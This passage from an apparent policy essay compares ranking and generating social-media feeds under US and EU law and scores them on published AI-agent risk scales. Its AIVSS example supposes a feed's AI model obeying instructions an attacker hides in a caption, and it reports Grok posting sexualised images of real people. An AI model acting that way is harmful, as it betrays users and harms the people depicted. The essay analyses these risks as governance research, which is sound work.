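A company that supplies both the generator and the feed should find it easier to label AI-generated content, since it knows which items it made. But Instagram recognised only some of the images from Meta's own generator, and Indicator found that Meta apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials, a widely supported record of a file's origin, to those files. A risk score should therefore give a company credit for supplying the generator only if the labels appear.

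It is less clear whether labels change what people do. Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled synthetic videos. But creators chose which videos to label, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The audits also don't measure viewers' beliefs or wellbeing. Measuring those would require trials like those researchers have run on political attitudes.

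### Viewer controls and limits on slop

TikTok and Pinterest now let users ask for less AI-generated content. How well these controls work depends on how many synthetic items the platform can identify. If 25% of a feed is synthetic and 55% of those items are unlabelled, removing only the labelled items would cut the synthetic share to about 15%. TikTok may also use signals other than labels, which could lower the share further.

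In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's more general controls. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies of each account with the same viewing history. On some copies they skipped videos on the topic, and on others they marked them "Not Interested". Both responses made videos on the topic less frequent. "Not Interested" usually worked better, though users have to press and hold the video or open the Share menu to find it.

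The reduction often didn't last. When some of the accounts started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. That might suit someone whose interest has returned, but it is a problem for someone trying to break a habit.

Kaplan and colleagues didn't test AI content, which may be harder to avoid by marking videos "Not Interested". If a user marks an AI-generated video about bread, TikTok could show them fewer bread videos instead of fewer AI-generated ones. A control for synthetic content needs to separate how a video was made from its topic.

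Other platforms have tried limiting the reach or earnings of synthetic content. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Snapchat will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed, and that YouTube has restricted payments for AI-generated copies of other people's work. Hutchinson's list gives no before-and-after measurements for either rule. A rule about wholly AI-generated videos would also miss many that mix synthetic and ordinary material. In the first round of TikTok searches by Stanusch and colleagues, 60 of the 183 synthetic posts also contained ordinary images or footage.

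Platforms remove some accounts, but often late. TikTok banned about 20 accounts with sexualised AI avatars after a BBC investigation, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). Of the 383 AI accounts that Stanusch and colleagues first identified, 68 had disappeared by November 2025, although some owners may have deleted their own. One of the 68 posted false news stories and had more than 85 million views before it disappeared. Its owner had at least two other accounts.

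The same platforms also pay for some of this content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* notes that TikTok's rewards programme pays creators largely for viral videos, which makes cheap AI content attractive to produce. Cutting those payments would probably reduce the incentive but not end it. Of the accounts Stanusch and colleagues studied, 129 had enough followers to join the programme, but only 13% of those accounts' posts met its other requirements. Some accounts made money elsewhere, by promoting health supplements or selling courses on how to make viral AI videos.

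## Law: arranging content and creating it

US courts often have to decide who made a piece of content, because a platform's legal protection depends on whether the content came from somebody else. For decades, judges have distinguished between arranging content and creating it, and some have now applied that distinction to AI-generated content.

### Section 230 and other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (Justia, *2017 US Code*, 2017).

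Suppose a baker uploads a video that falsely accuses a rival of using spoiled flour. The rival can sue the baker, but Section 230 generally protects the platform. If a platform employee repeated the accusation in a caption she wrote, the platform would have no protection for the caption because it helped create it. The rival would still have to prove his case, since losing that protection doesn't by itself make the platform liable.

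The phrase "in part" matters for AI tools, which usually combine a person's prompt with material the model adds. A user and a platform can both be responsible for the same item.

Section 230 covers, among other services, providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or organize, reorganize or translate it. A ranker performs several of the functions the law lists, but creating content isn't one of those listed.

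In February 2023, the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch said at oral argument that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content and so isn't protected by Section 230. He then said "Let's assume that's right" and moved on to his question, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. The remark was a premise for that question and has no legal force. The Court later resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

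### Disputes over ranking

For years, federal appeals courts mostly treated ranking as part of publishing. In Force v. Facebook (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 covered algorithms that allegedly suggested Hamas content to users. That same year, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of group recommendations and notifications. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains the reasoning in Force by analogy to a newspaper editor deciding where to place a story.

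The Supreme Court's July 2024 decision in Moody v. NetChoice gave plaintiffs a new argument. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Court sent it back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional, but the majority recognised a First Amendment right in content moderation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. On this view, a curated collection of other people's speech can be the curator's own expression. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

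The following month, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit applied that idea to Section 230 in Anderson v. TikTok. TikTok's main feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died after attempting it, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that Section 230 protects a platform only from claims over other people's speech. It concluded that if curating a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230.

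The court distinguished the feed from TikTok's search function, according to Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024). If Nylah had searched for the video, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. The ruling allowed part of the lawsuit to continue but didn't find TikTok liable.

If a platform's ranking is its own expression under the First Amendment, it does not necessarily follow that the videos it ranks are its own speech under Section 230. A newspaper expresses a view when it chooses which letters to print, but its readers still wrote the letters. Likewise, a ranked feed can be the platform's expression while each video in it remains someone else's information. Section 230 would protect little if selecting an item always made it the platform's own speech.

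The Fourth Circuit ruled the other way in February 2025. Dylann Roof murdered a pastor at a Charleston church in 2015, and in M.P. v. Meta the pastor's child argued that Facebook's design had helped to radicalise Roof. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims because arranging and sorting are "integral to the function of publishing" (quoted in MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*, 2025). According to Meta's brief to the Supreme Court (2025), the judges also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law.

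Federal appeals courts still disagreed in October 2026, when Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* put the Third Circuit on one side and the Fourth and Ninth on the other. A lawsuit over the same recommendation could therefore survive in Pennsylvania (Third Circuit) but fail in Maryland (Fourth Circuit).

Relatives and survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo sued social media companies for allegedly addicting and radicalising the gunman. A lower court dismissed the claims in 2025, holding that a platform that uses recommendation algorithms can still be a publisher of other people's content (quoted in New York Appellate Digest (2025)). New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three in November 2026, but mostly avoided that question. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the majority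 relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan. For companies such as Google and Reddit, it relied on causation, finding the shooter's actions so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* had instead reported that the decision kept Section 230 immunity for those companies.

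Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, doubted that the court's older test for "traditional editorial functions" could settle whether modern platforms' conduct qualifies. The majority limited its conclusion on causation to a case in which the platforms' features allegedly harmed the shooter, not the plaintiffs directly, so a teenager suing over her own addiction could still argue every point.

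In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, rejected the premise that a personalised feed is the platform's speech. He refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors addictive algorithmic feeds, and compared such feeds to a mirror of users' perceived interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts: Part Deux*. If he is right, the First Amendment argument in Anderson is much weaker for feeds that mainly follow users' behaviour. Crowell & Moring, the law firm behind the article, infers that such a feed should keep its Section 230 protection, while a feature that creates new output may lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. This is the firm's prediction, since Davila didn't rule on Section 230.

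### Two rulings about the same kind of fraud

The plaintiffs in these ranking cases sued over material that other people had posted. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California also had to consider a platform's own generator. He ruled on two lawsuits against Meta on the same day, both about ads that promoted Chinese penny stocks as part of a fraud.

The plaintiffs in the first case, Bouck v. Meta, had fallen for the scheme. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated text and images for the scammers' ads. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because Meta had allegedly created some of the false statements itself. In the second case, Suddeth v. Meta, financial professionals alleged that the ads falsely showed them endorsing the stocks and that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg dismissed that case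 under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers alone had produced the fraudulent content and Meta had only given them neutral tools for spreading it. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed the professionals to file a revised complaint.

The two cases come unusually close to a controlled comparison of ranking and generating, because they share a judge, a defendant and a type of fraud, and differ mainly in how the plaintiffs described Meta's role. Seeborg had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes what Meta's tools did. The same ads could have involved both generation and amplification.

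His reasoning about prompts applies to arrangement 2, in which users prompt the platform's generator. Suppose a scammer asks for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns, and the tool writes a new pitch that begins "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg attributed the new wording to Meta, though the scammer inspired the pitch. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* notes that this could hold even if the tool offers several versions and the advertiser picks one, so approving the final text may not make a person its only author.

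A serious argument against this result is that a generator works the same way for an honest advertiser as for a scammer, and its output depends on what the user types. Courts have called ranking tools neutral for similar reasons, and according to National Law Review, there is no obvious reason why the logic shouldn't extend to generation. Fortune (2025) describes a similar defence, that chatbots merely process users' input.

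But a generator can write the false sentence that deceives someone, which a ranker that treats all ads alike does not do. The defence is stronger when the model adds little. If a scammer types "earn 20% a week, guaranteed" and the tool only changes the font, the false promise is still his. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reads the decision roughly this way, with protection for material that a model repeats verbatim but not for anything new.

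Seeborg also relied on an earlier case, Forrest v. Meta, in which plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tools automatically adjusted ads to make people more likely to interact with them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his view that optimising an ad's appearance this way was enough to defeat the immunity. On that reasoning, a system that uses predicted engagement to alter an item is closer to an author than one that uses the same prediction to rank it in a feed.

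Seeborg still dismissed the Bouck case in June 2026, because the plaintiffs' successful argument had undermined the rest of it. If Meta helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the lawsuit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar cases against Meta in July. The reasoning in Bouck comes from a trial court at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

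A procedural change may make such reasoning matter more. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Seeborg's court, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, Techdirt's running commentary, that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early. If they are right, platforms will spend more time and money defending both rankers and generators, even in cases they win.

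### Images made on request

The same division between the prompt and the output is central to the lawsuits over Grok, the AI model that posted sexualised images of real people on X. In July 2026, its developer xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI was also facing lawsuits that sought to hold the company responsible for what Grok made (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In late September, a judge declined to pause one of these, a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

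These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a user can be responsible for requesting an illegal image and a company can be responsible for supplying a tool that makes it.

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota law has prohibited using software to make realistic sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation. Both the people who use the tools and the companies that provide them can be liable. xAI argued that the law violates free speech and could cover harmless edits, such as pictures of people in swimwear. A judge refused xAI's last-minute request to block the law because the company had waited almost three months to make it, but he hadn't yet ruled on whether the law was constitutional. IBTimes UK's *Court Rejects Musk's xAI Bid To Block 'AI Child Porn' Ban* (2026) also reports that xAI planned to limit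 Grok's image editing for users in Minnesota.

The law concerns what a tool can produce. An operator could comply by removing the capability and leaving Grok's permission to post untouched.

### Hosting and recommending in the European Union

Liability protection under the EU's Digital Services Act also depends on where information comes from. It covers information that a hosting service stores at a user's request, as long as the service doesn't know the content is illegal or acts quickly once it does. Section 230 has no such condition for most claims.

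Under the Act, an online platform is a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. A recommender system is an automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or decide its order or prominence. Both definitions easily fit a feed that only ranks content.

They fit less well when the platform generates items unasked. No user asked the platform to store the five hundred bread clips in arrangement 3, so the hosting protection shouldn't apply to them. The Act's introductory notes support this reading, since they exclude information the service itself provides. In arrangement 2, a user asks the platform to store the finished clip when she posts it. The platform could argue that the clip is hers, and an opponent could answer that the platform's model supplied most of it. European courts would have to decide how much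 the user's request counts.

The same wording leaves a possible gap. An app could accept no user uploads, make every clip itself and show each one to a single viewer. It would store nothing at a user's request and disseminate nothing to the public, so it may not be an online platform. Its ranker would then fall outside the Act's definition of a recommender system, which must belong to an online platform. Even with 100 million users, the app could avoid duties that apply to a rival that only ranks content. A platform like Instagram couldn't avoid those duties by adding generated clips, because it would still host users' posts.

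The strictest tier begins at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. Once the European Commission designates a platform as very large, the platform must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. A ranker can enter this tier without any change to its code or permissions if enough people join the platform. The risk assessment must cover how the whole service works, so the Commission could examine both Grok and X's ranker in its proceedings against X. The threshold reflects only part of a platform's reach because it is based on the number of users, not how often they see the output.

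### What the AI Act left out and what it requires

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a version of the AI Act that would have classified recommender systems as high-risk if very large social media platforms used them to recommend user-generated content. High-risk systems face requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

The proposal would have treated a ranker as high-risk even though it couldn't spend money, delete files or operate machinery. But its wording didn't fit generating feeds well. It arguably wouldn't have covered a ranker that handled only platform-made clips, because no user generated them, though it would still have covered one that mixed those clips with the baker's films. The final Act, adopted in 2024, left the entry out. Very large platforms still have to assess their recommenders under the Digital Services Act, so the omission doesn't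 show that lawmakers considered recommenders harmless.

The final Act does impose duties specific to generation. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect its origin. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial, though the rules are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since given providers of generators already on the market more time to add the markings.

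Ranking an item doesn't trigger the marking duty. In arrangement 1, the duty falls on whichever company supplied the tool that made the uploaded clip. In the other three arrangements, the platform supplies the generator, so it has to mark the clip. A marking may help viewers or other platforms recognize an item as synthetic, but it doesn't correct false content or make the item less compelling.

### The four arrangements under both systems

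No court has ruled on all four arrangements, so the table shows the most likely position, based on the American cases and the wording of the European law.

| Arrangement | Section 230 | EU hosting protection | Who must mark synthetic items in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranking only | Usually applies, but the Third Circuit excludes some recommendations | Normally applies | The supplier of the outside tool |
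| 2. Users prompt the platform's generator | Doubtful for what the model adds | Arguable, since a user asks for storage | The platform |
| 3. The platform generates unasked | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | The platform |
| 4. The platform generates for one viewer and learns from responses | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | The platform |

The biggest legal change comes between arrangements 1 and 3, when the platform takes over creating the item. Arrangement 4 adds little to the platform's legal exposure as an author, because the platform already made the item in arrangement 3. The training on viewers' responses in arrangement 4 could make generated items much more appealing, but it largely doesn't affect who counts as the author under either legal system.

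### Liability for authorship and the size of a risk

Who created a piece of content is a separate question from how much harm it could do. Suppose a platform's generator makes a clip with dangerous advice about preserving food. It reaches 500 people, and 2% of them follow the advice, which puts 10 people at risk. A user films a similar clip, and the platform's ranker shows it to 5 million people. Only 0.2% of them follow the advice, but that puts 10,000 people at risk. Under most appeals courts' view of ranking, the platform has better protection against claims over the second clip, even though its ranker put a thousand times as many people at risk.

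Courts also look for the cause of a particular injury, while a risk rating has to consider a whole population. The majority in the Buffalo case regarded the shooter's decision as too extraordinary to blame on the platforms, and Halligan worried that liability would spread very widely if a correlation between social media use and violence were enough. Those are reasonable limits on who should pay damages. But if a feed led one viewer in 100 million to commit a serious crime each year, a feed with two billion viewers would contribute to 20 such crimes a year. A rater could expect that number even if no one could prove that the feed led to any particular crime.

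Designers of ratings can still borrow some of the law's distinctions. Seeborg assessed the amplifying and the writing of ads separately, although both tools belonged to Meta's advertising system. A rating could likewise score a feed's ranker and its generator separately, so that adding a generator changes the record even when the list of permissions stays the same. For the generator, it would be useful to record the facts courts have had to ask about, such as how much of the item came from the user's prompt and whether a person approved the result.

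The Third Circuit's contrast between a feed and a search box suggests another distinction, based on how much control the user has. Nadia has some control over what she sees when she searches for "sourdough", and less when an app plays the next clip without being asked. This is true whether a person or a model made the clip.

The EU's user threshold is the easiest of these ideas to adopt, because an operator can count its users before anyone proves harm. A rating could raise the score gradually with audience size instead of copying the EU's sharp cutoff, under which a platform with 44 million users has much lighter duties than one with 46 million. It could also include viewing time, which the threshold leaves out.

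## Scoring the feeds on published rating scales

The EU's threshold is based on a platform's number of users. Scales for AI agents mostly measure other things, such as the tools an agent can use or how closely a person has to be involved. Four published scales rate the same feeds quite differently, and all four give little or no weight to audience size.

### What the four scales count

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, its power to affect the world, matters most for feeds. It depends on how much impact the agent can have in its environment and on the type of environment. A simulated environment is closed off, like a board game. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world only through people. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly. A matrix combines impact and environment into a level from E.0 to E.5. An agent that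 can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. One with constrained impact gets E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. Intermediate impact raises each of these by one level, and comprehensive impact by two.

ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 for efficacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. An agent's efficacy depends only partly on its permissions. More tools can raise its level, but so can moving it to an environment where its actions matter more.

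Singapore's framework relies more heavily on permissions. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It doesn't produce a numerical score. Organisations consider factors that affect the likelihood and impact of harm, including an agent's level of autonomy and access to sensitive data (Conventus Law, *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*). They should also limit an agent's access to tools and systems (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*).

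OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced the current draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. A rater starts with a known software flaw and its score on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. According to the security company Spektion, that score sets the minimum, and the rater then assesses ten factors that can make the flaw worse in an agent. Lakera's *Why we need OWASP's AIVSS* lists autonomy, memory, interaction with other agents and unpredictable behaviour among these factors. AIVSS is partly based on permissions, since tool misuse and access control violations head OWASP's list of core risks, but the score starts with a flaw rather than a list of permissions.

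Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate the user's role instead:

- L1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential.
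- L5, observer: the agent works alone, and the user can only monitor it or switch it off.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools as separate from its autonomy, so this scale isn't based on permissions. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator may still have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. A ranker similarly has few tools and makes individual decisions with almost no supervision.

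### Scores for the four arrangements

The scores in the next table illustrate how the published criteria could be applied to the feeds. The scales' authors did not assign these scores. The ranker and the generator have separate scores on the two autonomy scales.

| Scale | 1. Ranking only | 2. Users prompt the generator | 3. Platform generates unasked | 4. Generates for one viewer and trains on responses |
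|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.2 | E.2 | E.2 | E.2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Ranker A.3 | Ranker A.3, generator A.2 | Ranker A.3, generator A.4 | Ranker A.3, generator A.4 |
| Singapore | Probably out of scope | Probably out of scope | Arguably in scope, high autonomy | Arguably in scope, high autonomy |
| OWASP's AIVSS, given the same flaw | Starting score | Higher | Higher still | Possibly higher again |
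| Feng and colleagues | Ranker L5 | Ranker L5, generator L1 | Ranker L5, generator L5 | Ranker L5, generator L5 |

**Efficacy.** All four feeds work in a mediated environment, since they act only through their viewers. A ranker gets E.2 because ordering items is "a limited suite of actions", which is part of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of constrained impact. Arrangement 2 can also make items, but it stays at E.2 because ChatGPT-3.5 makes content too and gets that rating. Arrangements 3 and 4 also get E.2, since they change who starts the generation and what the model learns from, and neither is a criterion for efficacy.

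A rater could justify E.3 with evidence that a feed causes substantial and lasting change, but such evidence would raise the score of a ranking-only feed just as easily. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that putting agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy". Their matrix has no entry for the number of users, so a rater who follows it strictly won't record these spikes. They describe the matrix as initial guidance that needs refinement.

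**Autonomy.** The best precedent for a ranker is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which gets A.3 on a scale from A.0 to A.5. AlphaGo chooses its own moves while people start the games and deal with problems, much as a ranker orders feeds by itself using weights that staff set. The generator in arrangement 2 resembles ChatGPT-3.5, which gets A.2 because a person has to start each task. In arrangement 3, the generator picks a subject, makes the clip and publishes it, and staff step in only if something goes wrong. That fits A.4, Waymo's level. The generator in arrangement 4 is equally independent, so it gets the same score.

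The other two dimensions differ little between feeds. A rater might raise generality from G.1 (a single speciality) to G.2 when a system makes videos as well as ranking them. Goal complexity could be the same for every feed, because each can pursue the single goal of engagement.

**Singapore.** The framework covers systems that "do not just generate content" but plan, reason and act on a user's behalf, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* That probably excludes arrangements 1 and 2, which only rank content or generate it on request. In arrangements 3 and 4, the system plans what to make and publishes it, but for the operator rather than a user. If the framework applies, the autonomy factor is high in both. Their access to sensitive data may be no greater than in arrangement 1, where the ranker already reads viewing histories.

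**AIVSS** gives no score to a feed without a known flaw, even if the feed misleads millions of people while working as designed. To compare the arrangements, suppose an AI model in each feed will follow instructions that an attacker hides in a caption, and that this flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. Each feed then scores at least 6.0. Arrangement 2 adds unpredictability, because the same prompt can produce different clips. Arrangement 3 adds autonomy, because nobody has to approve a clip. In arrangement 4, continual training could make the output even less predictable. Spektion notes that each organisation does the AI-specific part of the calculation itself, so two raters could reach different scores for the same feed.

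**User's role.** Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request. Nadia requests a feed by opening the app. She doesn't have to plan or approve anything, and she can stop the ranker by closing the app, so L5 fits best. A "Not Interested" button gives her slightly more influence than L5 allows. A rater who considered such feedback important might choose L3.

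In arrangement 2, the generator's user is the person who types the prompt. The generator is L1 because it does nothing until she asks. Nadia watches the clip but isn't the generator's user, so the low score doesn't measure her control over what she sees. In arrangement 3, the operator's staff or software makes the initial request. The generator is L5 if they only monitor it, or L4 if staff approve every clip. Arrangement 4 is L5 for the same reason, and L4 would require an enormous staff to approve a separate clip for each of millions of viewers.

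*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels in its risk ratings and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. By that rule, a prompted generator would need the lightest controls and an ordinary ranker the strictest. But an agent at a low level can still have considerable influence over people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, warns that people may rely too much even on Level 1 agents.

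The scores change most between arrangements 2 and 3, when the system starts generating content without being asked. Training the generator on viewers' responses barely changes the scores, although theory and the AdLlama trial suggest that this training matters.

### Leaving the score unchanged

One answer is that a generator shouldn't affect a permission-based rating, because the system was always allowed to show items. The ranker could already put any video in the catalogue on Nadia's screen, and a generated clip reaches her in the same way. This approach keeps the rating more stable, because it changes when an engineer grants a new permission, which an auditor can check, and not every time the operator improves a model.

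But a permission has a scope as well as a type of action. An email assistant that can write only to an accountant's existing clients has less power than one that can write to anybody, although both have permission to send email. Permission to show existing videos is narrower than permission to show anything a model can make. Grok's image replies on X caused much more harm than its text replies, even though its account already had permission to reply.

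A defender of the unchanged score could answer that a ranker on a platform open to uploads was always allowed to show a wide range of videos. People can upload almost anything, and the ranker may show it before a moderator sees it. On this view, having a generator make the videos doesn't change what may appear in the feed.

That works well for common subjects such as baking, where the catalogue already has plenty of content. It works less well for content about one person that nobody else has a reason to make, such as a realistic video of Bob's friends. An unchanged score is therefore a reasonable count of permissions, but what the system can show may still differ greatly.

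### Counting the right to add items

The argument for a higher score is that the system can now write to the store it ranks from, so it could fill that store with whatever best serves its target. Companies often separate similar powers in their accounts departments, because an employee who can both add suppliers and approve payments could invent a supplier and pay it. On the toy scale, the line for changing or deleting files could also cover creating them, which would raise a generating feed from one point to two.

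However, saving a video in the operator's own storage is among the least harmful uses of write permission, because it doesn't overwrite anything and staff can delete the file. If it earns a point, so should every program that saves a log or a backup. A rule about storage could also miss arrangement 4. In the design by Wang and colleagues, a new item can go straight to the viewer without entering the catalogue, so the most personal generator might avoid the extra point.

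A better rule would count permission to publish an item that no person has decided to publish. Saving a backup wouldn't count, nor would a Vibes clip that a user checks and posts herself. Grok's automatic image replies would count, as would arrangements 3 and 4, whether or not the clip enters a catalogue. The rule also fits OWASP's advice on approval before posting and Singapore's call for checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action.

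Even this version works only if staff review the clips they approve. Suppose a member of staff spends five seconds on each of the five hundred bread clips the platform made on Saturday night. She could approve them all in about 42 minutes and keep the feed's score down without watching most of them to the end. Feng and colleagues call this problem "rubber stamping". They also point out that if an agent can do something harmful after one simple approval, its risk may be close to that of an agent that doesn't ask for approval.

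The proposal for autonomy certificates suggests a more cautious response to a new generator. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. Adding a tool such as a generator could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, and the new assessment could set the level higher, lower or the same.

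### Credit for control at creation

A generator could also lower the score, because the operator can refuse harmful prompts, as OpenAI did with Sora, and can record the prompt behind each item.

But an operator with this control may not use it well. X could have blocked Grok's sexualised images before they appeared, but it restricted the feature only after the scandal. Operators that profit from engagement also have a reason to keep their filters loose.

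Volume also matters, because a feed with good control over each item can still end up with more harmful items in total. In a hypothetical example, an upload feed receives a million videos a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its moderators catch 80% of those, leaving 200. A generating feed of the same size receives ten million prompts a day, because typing a sentence is easier than filming. If 0.1% of those prompts, or 10,000, would produce a harmful video, the operator has to stop 98% of them to end up with the same 200.

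Errors may also be less independent in a generated feed. Human bakers who give bad advice about storing dough will probably make different mistakes, but a generator that gets one fact about food safety wrong could repeat the error in thousands of clips.

The best reply is to give credit for results rather than for control itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does something similar for its AI models. The company first assesses what a model could do without safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold for concern, the company then assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, considering how well they work in tests, how widely it will deploy the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A feed could likewise have one score without safeguards and another with them. Sora's refusals would not have changed the first score, but they could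 have lowered the second if OpenAI had published how often they worked.

### Adding what permissions leave out

The fourth answer is that permissions never measured influence, so the scale needs replacing or supplementing whether or not a feed has a generator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this view. They suggest scale of impact, speed and reversibility as possible additions to their matrix, and argue that agents in very widely used services need a different kind of governance framework. They also favour reassessing each deployment regularly, because the same model can have a very different profile in a different product.

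Influence is hard to measure, though, and a disputed score may be less useful than a narrow one that everybody can check. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that the risk of persuasion and manipulation is difficult to evaluate before deployment and more amorphous than, for example, the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon. Reach alone also shouldn't raise a score, because a popular encyclopedia would then look dangerous.

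A rater can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the conditions for influence instead of measuring influence. The operator knows how many hours people spend watching, whether a person or the software decides what to make, and which models it trains on viewers' responses. A high figure for reach means that any harm per viewer would add up quickly, but it doesn't mean that the product is harmful, since an encyclopedia can also have high reach.

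Reach should not replace permissions altogether, because a score based only on reach would not reflect the danger of an assistant that has almost no audience but can forward an accountant's inbox to a thief.

### A supplemented score

A supplemented score could keep the count of permissions and add separate entries for reach, control over content and training on viewers' responses. The next table shows these entries for five invented systems. Every viewer watches for half an hour a day, and the permissions come from the original toy scale.

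| System | Permissions | Reach, in hours viewed per day | Control over content | What viewers' responses train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant for one accountant | 3 | 1 | Writes its own replies | Nothing |
| Arrangement 1 with 2 billion viewers | 1 | 1 billion | Orders items | Ranker |
| Arrangement 2 with 10 million viewers | 1 | 5 million | Makes what users request | Ranker |
| Arrangement 3 with 10 million viewers | 1 | 5 million | Chooses what to make | Ranker |
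| Arrangement 4 with 10 million viewers | 1 | 5 million | Chooses what to make for each viewer | Ranker and generator |

The email assistant ranks first on permissions, and the four feeds tie for second. The ranking-only feed has by far the greatest reach, and the assistant has the least. The three smaller feeds have the same permissions and reach but differ in their entries for control and training.

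Putting all five systems in a single order requires weights. Suppose an hour of viewing counts as 1 when the system only ranks items, 1.25 when it makes what people request, and 1.5 when it chooses what to make. The weight doubles if the operator also trains the generator on responses. Arrangement 4 then has a weight of 3.

| System | Calculation | Weighted hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 1, 2 billion viewers | 1 billion × 1 | 1 billion |
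| Arrangement 4, 10 million viewers | 5 million × 3 | 15 million |
| Arrangement 3, 10 million viewers | 5 million × 1.5 | 7.5 million |
| Arrangement 2, 10 million viewers | 5 million × 1.25 | 6.25 million |
| Email assistant | 1 × 1.5 | 1.5 |

These weights are guesses, but the position of the largest feed hardly depends on them. To match it, the feed in arrangement 4 would need a weight of 200 for an hour of its videos. The effects that researchers have measured are much smaller. Training on clicks made Meta's ad texts 6.7% more effective, and AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as expert debaters did.

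The order of the three smaller feeds is much less certain. If training on responses multiplied the weight by 1.067, in line with the advertising result, arrangement 4 would score 8 million, barely above arrangement 3. A trial that varied generation and training separately would help set these weights.

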